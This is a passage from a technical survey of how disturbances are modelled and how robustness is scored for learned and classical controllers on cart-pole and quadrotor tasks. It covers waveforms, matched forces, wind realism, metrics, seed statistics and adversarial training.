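Real faults do not always fit a single entry point. In *L1Quad*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) flew a real quadrotor with problems including a chipped propeller, a sloshing payload, off-centre weights and a falling battery voltage. A low battery weakens all four motors, which a simulator could represent as an action error that grows with the command or, equivalently, as a change in the plant's thrust parameter. Subtracting a constant force from each motor would model this poorly, because it would remove as much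 thrust in a gentle hover as in a hard climb.

### Five shapes over time

Glossop and colleagues use five waveforms, each of which makes a different demand on the controller:

| Shape | Course over time | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | a new random value at every step | whether small errors average out or build up |
| Step | jumps to a constant value and stays there | whether the controller can find a new balance |
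| Impulse | a constant value for two steps, then nothing | recovery from a sudden change in speed |
| Sawtooth | climbs steadily, drops at once, repeats | recovery from jolts that keep coming |
| Triangle | climbs and falls at the same rate, repeats | resistance to a slow, regular push |

An impulse on the plant is much like a bad starting state, because once it has passed, the plant is the same as before but moving faster. A step changes the conditions permanently. A policy without memory cannot directly detect a constant push, so it may settle away from its target. A sawtooth or triangle wave that starts from zero also contains a steady push, because its average is half its peak.

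The period of a repeating disturbance matters as much as its size. A sinusoidal force of amplitude *A* moves a free mass *m* by up to *A*/(*mω*²) either side of the middle, where *ω* is the frequency in radians per second. With a force amplitude of 0.05 N, an uncontrolled 27 g drone sways 19 cm either way if the cycle takes two seconds and 3 m if it takes eight. The slower force gives the controller more time to respond, but it also pushes the drone much further off course if the controller responds weakly.

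In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, changing the shape of the disturbance reversed the ranking of two controllers. Each of their three simulated winds combines a sine wave of size 0.05 and a two-second period with one other component: a constant 0.05, a sine wave of the same size with an eight-second period, or random noise. On an elliptical path with the constant added, PID had horizontal errors of 0.168 and 0.285 m along the two axes, smaller than the 0.213 and 0.311 m of a learned actor-critic controller. With the eight-second wave instead, PID's errors rose to 0.483 and 0.354 m, while the learned controller's were 0.344 and 0.271 m. The ranking reversed in the same way on a rectangular path, so either controller could have appeared more robust in a test with only one of these winds.

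Zhang and colleagues' own hybrid of learning and PID had the lowest horizontal errors in all three winds. It also beat PID on a real Crazyflie in artificial wind, with errors of about 5 cm on each axis, compared with 8 and 9 cm for PID. That flight test did not include the actor-critic controller, whose rank had depended on the waveform.

### Random, fixed and hostile disturbances

A fixed disturbance, such as a 2 N step at the same moment of every episode, tests all controllers under the same conditions and makes failures easy to replay, but it covers very few cases. If the starting state is also fixed and the policy is deterministic, all 25 episodes in a set of 25 will be identical. Random disturbances cover more cases but need many episodes and may still miss the worst cases.

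An adversarial disturbance is one that an opponent chooses, usually after seeing the state, to make the controller fail. The opponent has a budget, which caps the size of the disturbance. If an opponent pushes a free cart 50 times in one second, always with the same strength and in the same direction, the pushes add the momentum of 50 pushes. The same pushes in random directions mostly cancel, and typically add the momentum of about 7 (the square root of 50).

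An opponent that knows the state is stronger still. The steady 0.5 N wind in the last section made it harder to recover from a lean to one side and easier to recover from a lean to the other. If an opponent can reverse that wind at will, the lower recovery limit, 0.046 radians, applies on both sides. Adversarial results can therefore be interpreted only alongside the opponent's budget, and a test at a single budget may not separate the methods, because all of them may cope or none may. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for adversarial tests, computes its scores across several budgets and random seeds.

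Gu and colleagues used a language model as the opponent. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the policy to act on. A PPO policy controlling a simulated four-legged robot lost more reward with these false states than with uniform random noise that had the same limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The false states did more harm when introduced every 100 steps than every 500. Random values between 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5, so the noise included a constant offset and was not a neutral baseline.

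### Matched and unmatched disturbances

A disturbance is matched if it acts through the same channel as the control input. A 5 N push on the cart is matched, so the motor can cancel it by pushing back with 5 N if it has that much force to spare, and the rest of the task is unchanged.

A push on the pole is unmatched. Suppose that a steady horizontal force *f* acts at the tip of a pole of mass *m_p* and length 2*l*. For the pole to stay still above a still cart, it must lean into the push until its weight balances the force. Taking moments about the hinge gives

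$$f\cdot 2l\cos\theta = m_p g\, l\sin\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tan\theta = \frac{2f}{m_p g}$$

A push of 0.1 N forces a 0.1 kg pole to lean 11.5 degrees if the cart is to stay in place. A stronger motor would not help, because holding the cart in place takes only 0.1 N. The controller could instead keep the pole upright by pushing the cart with 2.1 N, but the cart would then accelerate at 2 m/s² and reach the end of Anderson's track in about 1.5 seconds.

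Forces on these two channels are therefore not comparable in newtons. Under Anderson's rules, a perfect controller with a 10 N motor could withstand a steady push of nearly 10 N on the cart but only about 0.10 N at the tip of the pole, because a stronger push would require the pole to lean past the 12-degree limit. Glossop and colleagues conclude that learned policies resist action disturbances better than external forces, but part of that gap would appear for any controller because the almost hundredfold difference comes from the plant. A fairer comparison would divide each disturbance by the largest one that an ideal controller could survive on that channel.

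Glossop and colleagues apply the tap at the top of the pole in their main text and at its centre of mass in their supplement. Moving the force to the centre of mass halves its leverage, so the pole has to lean 5.8 degrees instead of 11.5 to balance a steady 0.1 N.

For the quadrotor, Wu and colleagues write the distinction into the equations of motion:

$$\dot x = f(x) + B\,(u + \sigma_m) + B^{\perp}\sigma_{um}$$

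The control input *u* consists of the total thrust and three turning moments. The matched disturbance *σ_m* has the same four components and adds directly to *u*. The unmatched disturbance *σ_um* has two components, the sideways forces in the plane of the propellers. *B* and *B*^⊥ convert these disturbances into accelerations. A downdraught of 0.05 N on a level drone is matched, so 0.05 N of extra thrust cancels it. A side wind of the same strength is unmatched, which is why the drone in the last section had to tilt before it could counter the wind.

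These directions rotate with the drone. When it banks steeply, much of the force from a horizontal wind acts along the thrust axis and becomes matched. The same gust can therefore be harder or easier to resist in hover than in a fast turn, depending on which way the drone is leaning.

Controllers that estimate disturbances in flight treat matched and unmatched ones differently. *Performance, Precision, and Payloads*, a 2021 paper on adaptive quadrotor control, cancels matched disturbances directly at the rotors and notes that sideways disturbances, which are unmatched, can't be corrected this way. *L1-Adaptive MPPI Architecture for Robust and Agile Control of Multirotors* (2020) leaves the sideways part to the main controller, which can still remove it indirectly by tilting the drone. Unmatched disturbances are therefore slower and harder to cancel, but only sometimes impossible.

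### White noise depends on the control rate

In most simulators, white noise is a new random force at every control step, held until the next one. Its strength depends on how long a step lasts. A force with standard deviation *σ* that lasts for Δ*t* changes the speed of a mass *m* by a random amount of typical size *σ*Δ*t*/*m*. Over a time *T* there are *T*/Δ*t* such changes, and because they are independent, their variances add:

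$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{T}{\Delta t}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2\Delta t^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta t\,T}{m^2}$$

If the controller runs four times as fast, Δ*t* falls to a quarter and the typical speed error halves, even though *σ* is the same. The effect of an impulse defined as two steps long falls to a quarter, because it is proportional to Δ*t*. The effect of a sustained push does not depend on the control rate. The table gives the sideways speed that a 0.05 N disturbance of each kind leaves in an uncontrolled 27 g drone after one second.

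| Control rate | Sustained push | White noise (typical) | Two-step impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 185 cm/s | 37 cm/s | 15 cm/s |
| 100 per second | 185 cm/s | 19 cm/s | 4 cm/s |
| 400 per second | 185 cm/s | 9 cm/s | 1 cm/s |

A paper that reports *σ* without the control rate doesn't fully specify how strong the noise is. To keep the noise equally severe across rates, *σ*²Δ*t* has to stay constant, so *σ* must be twice as large at 100 steps per second as at 25. The noise's strength also depends on whether the simulator draws new noise at each control step or at each physics step, since the physics often runs much faster.

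The same problem can arise within a single comparison. Yuan and colleagues tested several controllers on the cart-pole with white noise on the input. GP-MPC, a form of model predictive control that learns corrections to its model from data, ran at a lower rate than the others to save computing time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this let the input noise accumulate and hurt its score, so the score may reflect the lower rate as much as any weakness in the method.

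### How realistic does the wind have to be?

None of these waveforms looks much like weather. Real wind has a mean, gusts of many sizes and organised structures such as vortices. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, tested whether such detail matters in training. The study trained PPO policies in five kinds of simulated air and tested each policy in all five:

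- calm air;
- single smooth gusts, whose speed rises and falls as *w*(*s*) = (*w_m*/2)[1 − cos(2π*s*/*d_m*)], where *s* is the distance into the gust, *w_m* its peak speed and *d_m* its length;
- statistical turbulence, which is random wind with the mix of fast and slow fluctuations that aviation standards prescribe, but no organised structure;
- statistical turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts;
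- a large-eddy simulation, which solves the equations of airflow on a grid and approximates the swirls too small for it.

Huang matched the windy versions for mean speed, relative turbulence strength and typical eddy size, so they differed mainly in structure. The large-eddy simulation took about 20 hours on 16 processor threads to produce the final ten-minute record, while the gust formula needs almost no computation.

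The main drone was a simulated 0.83 kg racing quadrotor that had to hover at a height of 1 m. Its policies set the four motor speeds directly, 30 times a second, and received no measurement of the wind. Huang trained five policies with different random seeds in each kind of air and flew each one ten times per test condition. The whole evaluation came to 7,290 episodes, including two classical controllers. These are the crash rates in the main comparison, with 50 flights behind each learned entry:

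| Training or controller | Calm | Gusts | Statistical | Vortices | Large-eddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, calm | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| PPO, gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| PPO, statistical | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| PPO, vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, large-eddy | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PID, transferred gains | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric, tuned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

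The learned policies' position RMSE stayed between 0.29 and 0.33 m in all 25 combinations. Policies did not do consistently better in the conditions they had trained in, and even those trained in calm air usually survived the most realistic wind.

The crash rates do not support Huang's claim that gust training ranked first in every test column. Gust training was best in calm air and tied with vortex training in gusts, but in each of the other three columns it had one crash and vortex training had none. In the 250 flights per row, policies trained with vortices crashed twice, those trained with gusts four times and those trained on the large-eddy simulation five times. These differences are too small to rank the three. The calm and statistical rows are clearly worse, with 18 and 22 crashes, but each row includes only five policies, and a single bad one could account for most of the crashes.

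The narrower conclusion holds, since policies trained on gusts that take little compute to generate did about as well as those trained on the compute-heavy simulation. It is less clear that this would hold elsewhere, because the wind had little effect on this drone. An 8 m/s wind accelerated it by about 0.5 m/s², which takes a tilt of only 3 degrees to counter. The motors could lift more than four times the drone's weight, and no learned policy reached the thrust limit, so the structure of the wind could make little difference.

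The simulator also leaves out some of that structure. It applies the wind as a drag force at the drone's centre of mass, so a gust that hits one side harder than the other cannot twist the drone. The cells of the large-eddy grid are 0.78 m wide and the racer is only 0.22 m from tip to tip, so the simulation lacks the small swirls that would act on individual propellers. Those swirls are arguably what a realistic wind would add. Hovering also leaves more thrust in reserve than flying a fast path would.

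The two classical rows also need careful interpretation. The PID gains came from the 27 g Crazyflie, and Huang did not retune them for a drone 30 times heavier. The PID flights ended about 0.2 seconds after the start, during the initial climb, so they are evidence about the transferred gains, not about how PID performs in wind. The geometric controller, which Huang tuned once on the racer in calm air, never crashed. Its RMSE in wind was 0.14 to 0.16 m, about half that of the learned policies.

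A second set of 5,040 episodes used the 27 g drone, which the same 8 m/s wind accelerates at about 8 m/s² and which must tilt 39 degrees to counter it. The kind of training air appeared to matter more for this drone. In statistical turbulence at that speed, crash rates ranged from 36% for policies trained in calm air to 58% for those trained with vortices, although vortex training had led to the fewest crashes on the racer. Huang states that gust training again gave the best results, which is hard to reconcile with calm training having the lowest crash rate in the quoted range. At this wind speed, the geometric controller crashed in 0 to 10% of flights and PID in 60 to 90%, this time with gains meant for the drone. Every controller failed at 12 m/s.

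The results from the two drones suggest that the ratio of wind force to available thrust matters more than how realistic the wind is. They do not show which kind of wind a controller should be trained in when that ratio is high, which is when the choice would matter most.

### Giving the controller an estimate of the wind

An alternative to making the training wind more realistic is to give the policy an estimate of the wind. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) does this in simulation for a 2.59 kg drone with no wind sensor. The drone leans into the wind, so its tilt, acceleration and motor commands provide indirect information about the wind. A neural network with memory learned to estimate the mean wind from these signals, with an error of 0.40 m/s averaged over a flight.

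A PPO policy received this estimate and added corrections to the commands of a PD controller, which is PID without the term for accumulated past error. Al Tasim and Sun compared the PD controller with and without the policy on 225 pairs of flights, covering five paths and mean winds from 4 to 12 m/s. The two flights in each pair had identical wind and sensor noise. The average horizontal RMSE fell from 1.32 m with PD alone to 0.68 m with the policy added, and the policy improved the result in every pair.

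To find out how much of this improvement came from the wind estimate, they flew the same policy with its two wind inputs set to zero. Its RMSE was 0.99 m, so they credit the estimate with 48% of the improvement. They call this figure conservative, but it may well be too high. The network had learned to rely on those inputs, and setting them to zero falsely indicated still air rather than unknown wind. A policy trained from the start without wind inputs might have learned to infer the wind from its tracking error and closed part of the gap.

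The estimate accounted for 38% of the improvement at 4 m/s, 66% at 8 m/s and 38% at 12 m/s. In a separate set of climbing flights, the estimate slightly worsened horizontal tracking in the lightest wind, where its errors affected tracking more than the wind did. It did not help height control, as expected for an estimate of horizontal wind.

Al Tasim and Sun used only one model of turbulence, so their results do not show whether a more realistic one would have changed the outcome. They do suggest that the mean wind is worth estimating, since the network estimated only that, ignoring individual gusts, and tracking still improved considerably. An integral term, which the PD controller lacks, would also compensate for the mean wind, because it accumulates error under a steady push until the quadrotor leans far enough to cancel it. A comparison with a well-tuned PID controller would show how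 much of the improvement requires a learned estimate.

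## How robustness is scored

Each point on a robustness curve summarizes many episodes in one number. Researchers must choose how to score each episode and how to combine the scores, and either choice can change which controller ranks highest.

### Reward and cost within one episode

The simplest score is total reward. When a policy earns one point per upright step, all policies that last until the time limit get the same score, and most last that long when the disturbance is mild. *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for the Gymnasium software library, explains that versions of OpenAI Gym before 0.26 gave the same "done" signal whether the pole had fallen or time had run out. Code that counts every "done" as a failure would therefore record a failure even when a policy balanced the pole to the end.

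A quadratic cost can separate policies that all survive, but the total cost is misleading if the episode ends at a fall. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 0.1 per step for 250 steps, for a total of 25. Another incurs 0.2 per step and drops the pole at step 50, for a total of 10. The second policy scores better because its episode ended 200 steps earlier.

Glossop and colleagues avoid this by turning the cost into a positive reward. Their paper gives three formulas, for the cost of a step, the return of an episode and the average over *N* = 25 episodes, which amount to the following:

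$$c_i = e_i^{\top} W_x\, e_i + v_i^{\top} W_u\, v_i$$

$$G_j = \sum_{i=1}^{L_j} \exp(-c_i)$$

$$\bar G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{G_j}{L_j}$$

Here *e_i* is the difference between the state and its goal at step *i*, *v_i* is the same difference for the control input *u*, and *W_x* and *W_u* are fixed weights. *L_j* is the number of steps in episode *j*. (In the paper, both sums start at 0 and so have one term too many, presumably a slip in the notation.)

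A perfect step earns 1. A cost of 0.1 earns 0.90, a cost of 1 earns 0.37 and a cost of 5 earns 0.007. A few very bad steps therefore can't dominate the score for the whole episode, but the score barely reflects how bad they were. A policy with a steady cost of 0.7 scores 0.50, and so does one that is perfect for half the episode and has a very high cost for the other half.

The effort term can also penalise a correct response. If *u* is the controller's command, even an ideal controller loses points for cancelling a steady push on the cart. *W_u* determines how many points it loses.

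### Dividing by the length of the episode

The third formula divides each return by the actual length of the episode, which the paper says can be lower than the maximum of 250 steps. This matters if a policy does well for a while and then falls:

| Policy | Steps completed | Reward per step | Return ÷ actual length | Return ÷ 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls early | 50 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Survives | 250 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

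Under the printed formula, the policy that drops the pole scores higher. Dividing by 250 instead counts every missing step as zero, which is reasonable because zero is the worst score a step can get.

Whether this affected the published curves depends on how the code ends an episode. Yuan and colleagues, whose suite Glossop and colleagues used, describe ending an episode at a large lean only when the reward is one point per step. The results suggest that many episodes continued after the pole fell. In several tests the average score drops almost to zero, whereas an episode that stopped at the fall would usually have kept the reward from its good early steps. Some of the RMSE values in the same paper are also too large for episodes that stopped there. The termination rule in the code is still worth checking before reusing the formula.

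### RMSE after control is lost

RMSE squares the error *e_i* at each of an episode's *L* steps, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert e_i\rVert^2}$$

For the 2D quadrotor, Yuan and colleagues include only the horizontal and vertical position, so the result is in metres. For the cart-pole, they use the full state, which mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, so the result has no meaningful unit. A cart one metre off centre counts as much as a pole leaning by one radian, or 57 degrees.

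In their supplement, Glossop and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.18 for plain PPO on the cart-pole it was trained on. The RMSE rose to 17.27 when they multiplied the plant's parameters by 1.5, but only to 6.88 when they multiplied them by 8. Judged by RMSE alone, PPO appears to have handled the larger change better.

Both values are far above anything a balanced pole would produce, so PPO had evidently lost control in both cases. RMSE then measured how far and how fast the cart and pole moved. If the pole length and both masses grow together, errors grow 2.3 times more slowly on the larger plant, and the same force accelerates the cart 5.3 times less. After control is lost, the larger plant's cart would therefore travel less far in the same time, which probably explains the lower score. But the larger plant is harder to stabilize, since a motor of the same strength can recover only from leans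 5.3 times smaller, so RMSE no longer ranks disturbances by severity once control is lost.

An average RMSE can also mix successes with failures. PPO's average RMSE was 2.53 ± 5.96 with noise on both observations and actions. If 22 of 25 episodes scored 0.4 and the other three scored 18, the result would be 2.5 ± 5.8, even though no episode scored near the average. Reporting the share of episodes that lost control, and then the RMSE of the rest, is more informative. The RMSE of the rest is misleading on its own because it leaves out the crashes, so a controller that crashes in every strong gust is scored only on its easy flights.

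Ending an episode at success also distorts RMSE. Huang notes that the geometric controller's calm-air flights ended when the quadrotor reached the target, so their RMSE mostly reflected error during the climb.

### What counts as a crash

The crash rate is the share of episodes that end in failure, as the experimenter defines it. Huang counts an episode as a failure if the drone touches the ground, tilts more than 60 degrees, or leaves the permitted space. A drone hovering at a 60-degree tilt is resisting a side force of 1.7 times its weight. Huang's racing drone has a maximum thrust of 4.17 times its weight, so in principle it could hover at a 76-degree tilt against a side force of 4 times its weight, but Huang's rule would count that as a crash. None of the winds in the study came close to this point, but in a much harsher test the crash rate would partly depend on the tilt limit, because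 it could include drones that were still under control.

The crash rate also doesn't capture poor performance that stops short of a crash. In statistical turbulence, neither Huang's vortex-trained policies nor the geometric controller crashed, but the policies had twice the position error.

### Averages, tails and the worst episode

Suppose that a policy keeps the pole up for all 250 steps in 22 episodes and drops it at step 50 in the other three. Common summaries of these 25 episodes differ widely:

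| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 250 |
| Interquartile mean | 250 |
| Mean | 226 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 130 |
| Worst episode | 50 |

The mean of the worst fifth is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a return whose value at percentile *τ* is *Z*(*τ*), Glossop and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Z(\tau)\,d\tau$$

With *α* = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst 20% of returns, and with *α* = 1 it is the ordinary mean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. It defines CVaR for losses, where the worst outcomes are in the upper tail, so anyone comparing two papers needs to check whether each uses returns or losses.

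The interquartile mean comes from the standard work on evaluation in this field, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) by Agarwal and colleagues. As *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, it discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so a few outliers can't dominate. This makes it a good measure of typical performance, but in a robustness test the discarded bottom quarter contains the failures.

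Worst-episode results from tests with different numbers of episodes are not comparable, because running more episodes makes a rare failure much more likely to appear. A policy that crashes in 2% of episodes has a 40% chance of crashing at least once in 25 episodes and a 99% chance in 250.

### Reducing a curve to one number

The area under a robustness curve, divided by the range tested, is the average score over all disturbance sizes:

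$$A = \frac{1}{\delta_{\max}}\int_0^{\delta_{\max}} S(\delta)\,d\delta$$

where *S*(*δ*) is the score at disturbance size *δ*. Chen and colleagues use a coarse version of this when they average scores over their tested conditions. The result depends on where the range ends. Suppose that policy C scores 1 for pushes up to 4 N and 0 beyond, while policy D's score falls evenly from 1 with no push to 0 at 10 N. Over pushes up to 4 N, C leads by 1.0 to 0.8. Over pushes up to 10 N, D leads by 0.5 to 0.4. The lead changes hands when the range passes about 5.5 N, so a researcher who picks the range after seeing the curves can pick the winner.

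Another option is to report the largest disturbance at which performance is still acceptable. On Huang's 27 g drone, the learned policies reached a 50% crash rate at wind speeds between 7.4 and 8.9 m/s, and PID reached it at 6.5 m/s. An operator can compare such figures with a weather forecast, though few would accept a 50% crash rate.

The relative drop, (*S*(0) − *S*(*δ*))/*S*(0), compares the disturbed score with nominal performance. It makes policies that were poor to begin with look robust. In one of Glossop and colleagues' tests, a variant of RAAC, a method that can train for CVaR instead of the mean, never learned to balance the pole. Its RMSE rose only 3% when a random force tapped the pole, from 21.7 to 22.4, because it was already failing without the disturbance. PPO's RMSE rose a hundredfold, from 0.20 to 20.5.

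Relative drops are more useful for comparing several disturbances on a single policy. Chen and colleagues tested a two-armed robot policy that works from camera images. At the harshest disturbance levels, it kept 95% of its nominal performance when they changed gravity but only 33% when they blurred the images, which shows where that policy needs work.

Averaging over different tasks requires a common scale. Chen and colleagues use

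$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where *R̄* is the mean raw score and the two reference scores are fixed for each task. On a simulated hopping robot, 100 means the score of an expert policy. On a simulated lunar lander, it means the undisturbed score of one standard algorithm. A 5-point lead can therefore mean different things on different tasks, and a low upper reference gives a task more influence on the average.

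### Training seeds and evaluation episodes

Chance enters a robustness score in two places. The training seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, affects the network's initial weights and the actions it tries, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy from one seed and a bad one from another. The evaluation episodes then differ in their gusts, noise or starting states. If *K* policies fly *m* episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

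$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K m}$$

where *σ_s* is the spread between policies and *σ_e* the spread between episodes of one policy. Extra episodes shrink only the second term. Even a million flights with five policies would leave the first term unchanged.

For a crash rate of 10% over 50 flights, Huang gives the usual standard error, √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or about 4 percentage points. That formula assumes the flights are independent, but they aren't, because each of five policies flew ten of them and a bad policy's flights will tend to fail together.

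If all five crashes come from one policy, the five crash rates are 50%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The average is still 10%, but the standard deviation between policies is 22 points and the standard error is 22/√5, or 10 points. With so few policies, a 95% confidence interval extends about 28 points either way, which is too wide to predict much about how the next trained policy would do. If each policy had crashed once instead, 4 points would be a fair estimate of the standard error. The pooled total is the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each policy.

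Classical controllers have no training seed, so their flights can be independent if the winds are. Huang states that each entry has 50 flights, but the totals imply only ten for each classical controller in each test condition. Learned policies flew 6,750 of the 7,290 episodes, which leaves 540 for the two classical controllers across 27 conditions.

The geometric controller's crash rate of 0% in a given wind is therefore probably based on ten flights. The usual formula would give an error of zero, which cannot be right. The Wilson interval, which still works near 0% and 100%, includes true crash rates of up to 28% after ten flights without a crash, and up to 7% after 50.

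### How many seeds are enough?

A "±" in a results table can show either a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval. As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains, the standard deviation describes how much separate runs vary, while the confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their mean. The paper computes the interval as the mean ± 1.96*σ*/√*n*, for *n* runs with standard deviation *σ*. The factor 1.96 suits large samples. For five runs it should be 2.78, which makes the interval about 40% wider.

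Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals. To compute one, the researcher draws runs at random from the actual results, with repeats allowed, recomputes the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that the intervals were good with ten runs but too narrow with three. The scores in that check combined many tasks, and they caution that the method is less useful for a few runs on a single task, which is usual with cart-pole. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, also warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

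*CRAX* (2026) introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning and trains every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree. Close agreement between three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

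The number of seeds needed to detect a true difference Δ between two methods, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\Delta}\right)^2 \text{ per method}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. With the 22-point spread in the crash example, detecting a 10-point difference in crash rate would take about 80 policies per method.

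Huang uses five seeds per training condition and acknowledges that formal tests would be too weak. Instead, Huang claims that one kind of training transfers better only where the difference between seed means exceeds the standard deviation between seeds. With five seeds per condition, a difference right at this threshold is only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time.

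Chen and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark also uses five seeds for most tasks, with 20 episodes per condition. They average the episodes within each seed, then report the mean and standard deviation across seeds, which avoids treating 100 episodes as 100 independent trials. For their humanoid and robot-arm tests, they use three seeds and 128 episodes per condition. The results are precise for each of the three policies but much less informative about what a fourth training run would produce.

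### Pairing the disturbances

Comparing two controllers takes fewer episodes if both face the same gusts. The variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores. If a gust that troubles one controller usually troubles the other, *ρ* is high. With equal spreads and *ρ* = 0.9, the variance is a tenth of what it would be with separate gusts, so a tenth as many episodes give the same precision. Al Tasim and Sun's 225 pairs of flights in identical wind have this advantage.

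Researchers can also pair training runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same 50 training seeds for every variant of its method, takes the difference between runs with the same seed, and bootstraps over the seeds. Pairing runs probably helps less than pairing gusts, because two algorithms soon use their random numbers differently and their runs diverge. But pairing gusts doesn't reduce the variation caused by luck in training, so a comparison of training methods still needs many policies.

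### Choosing a score

| Question | Suitable score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the controller keep the plant under control? | Crash rate | The definition of a crash, and the result for each policy |
| How accurate is it while in control? | Position RMSE over surviving episodes | Crash rate |
| How well does it meet the objective it trained on? | Return divided by the maximum episode length | The rule for ending an episode |
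| How large a disturbance can it withstand? | Largest disturbance with an acceptable crash rate | The whole robustness curve |
| How will it do over a known mix of conditions? | Average weighted by how often each condition occurs | The range and the weights |
| How bad are the bad cases? | CVaR | The fraction *α* and the number of episodes |
| Which disturbance hurts this policy most? | Drop relative to nominal performance | Nominal performance |
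| Which training method is better? | Difference between means over training seeds | Confidence interval and number of seeds |

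## Which training methods resist disturbances best on these tasks

No training method has proved the most robust on both the cart-pole and the quadrotor. Varying the pole and the masses during training gave the largest gain on the cart-pole, but the same approach barely helped on the quadrotor. Most of the evidence comes from Glossop and colleagues, who trained controllers with plain and robust methods in one simulator and tested them under the same disturbances.

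### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training trains a policy against a second learner that chooses harmful disturbances. The idea comes from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that limits how much error a disturbance of a given size can cause. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) turned it into a game between an actor, which controls the system, and a disturber, which searches for the worst disturbance. The score depends on both the error and the size of the disturbance, and it penalizes the disturber for using more force. For a linear pendulum, the learned controller matched the one derived analytically from H∞ theory. In a swing-up task, it still worked after changes in the pendulum's weight and friction that made a standard learned controller fail.

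Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought the game to neural networks. Their method, RARL, looks for

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

where the policy *μ* chooses the action *a* and the adversary *ν* chooses the disturbance *b*. Both see the state. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the policy for several rounds to raise the reward.
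2. Freeze the policy and train the adversary for several rounds to lower it.

Pinto and colleagues argue that training against an adversary also prepares a policy for parameter mismatch, because a system with changed parameters behaves like the original system with extra forces. If we ignore the pole, a cart that is 10% too heavy responds to a 10 N push as the usual cart would to 9.1 N, so an adversary could reproduce the effect of the extra mass by subtracting 0.9 N. The argument holds only up to the adversary's force limit. With a limit of 0.5 N, the adversary could reproduce the effect of a cart only about 5% too heavy under the same push.

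On the cart-pole, RARL's adversary pushed on the centre of the pole and learned to push a leaning pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up towards the end of the track. RARL and the baseline, TRPO, both earned the maximum reward of 1,000 without disturbances, but RARL kept more of its reward when the test pole had a different mass.

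The adversary's strength needs tuning. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the policy from succeeding. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025), alternating training also takes twice the usual number of training samples when the adversary falsifies observations. Their alternative calculates the worst false observation from the policy's own value estimates, so the adversary needs no separate training runs.

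*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same theory differently, training the policy together with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from balance that shrinks over time if the system is stable. On a simulated cart-pole, the policy recovered from impulses four to six times as large as the controller's maximum force, while the other methods almost always failed. Recovery is possible despite limited control authority because the impulses are brief. A push of five times the motor's maximum force that lasts 0.02 seconds delivers only as much momentum as the motor can cancel in 0.1 seconds.

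### Several opponents instead of one

A policy trained against one adversary may learn to counter only that adversary's behavior. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall when the wind stops or reverses.

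Their method, RAP, trains against a population of *n* adversaries:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim U(1,n)}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r\big(s_t,\ a_t + \kappa\, b^i_t\big)\right]$$

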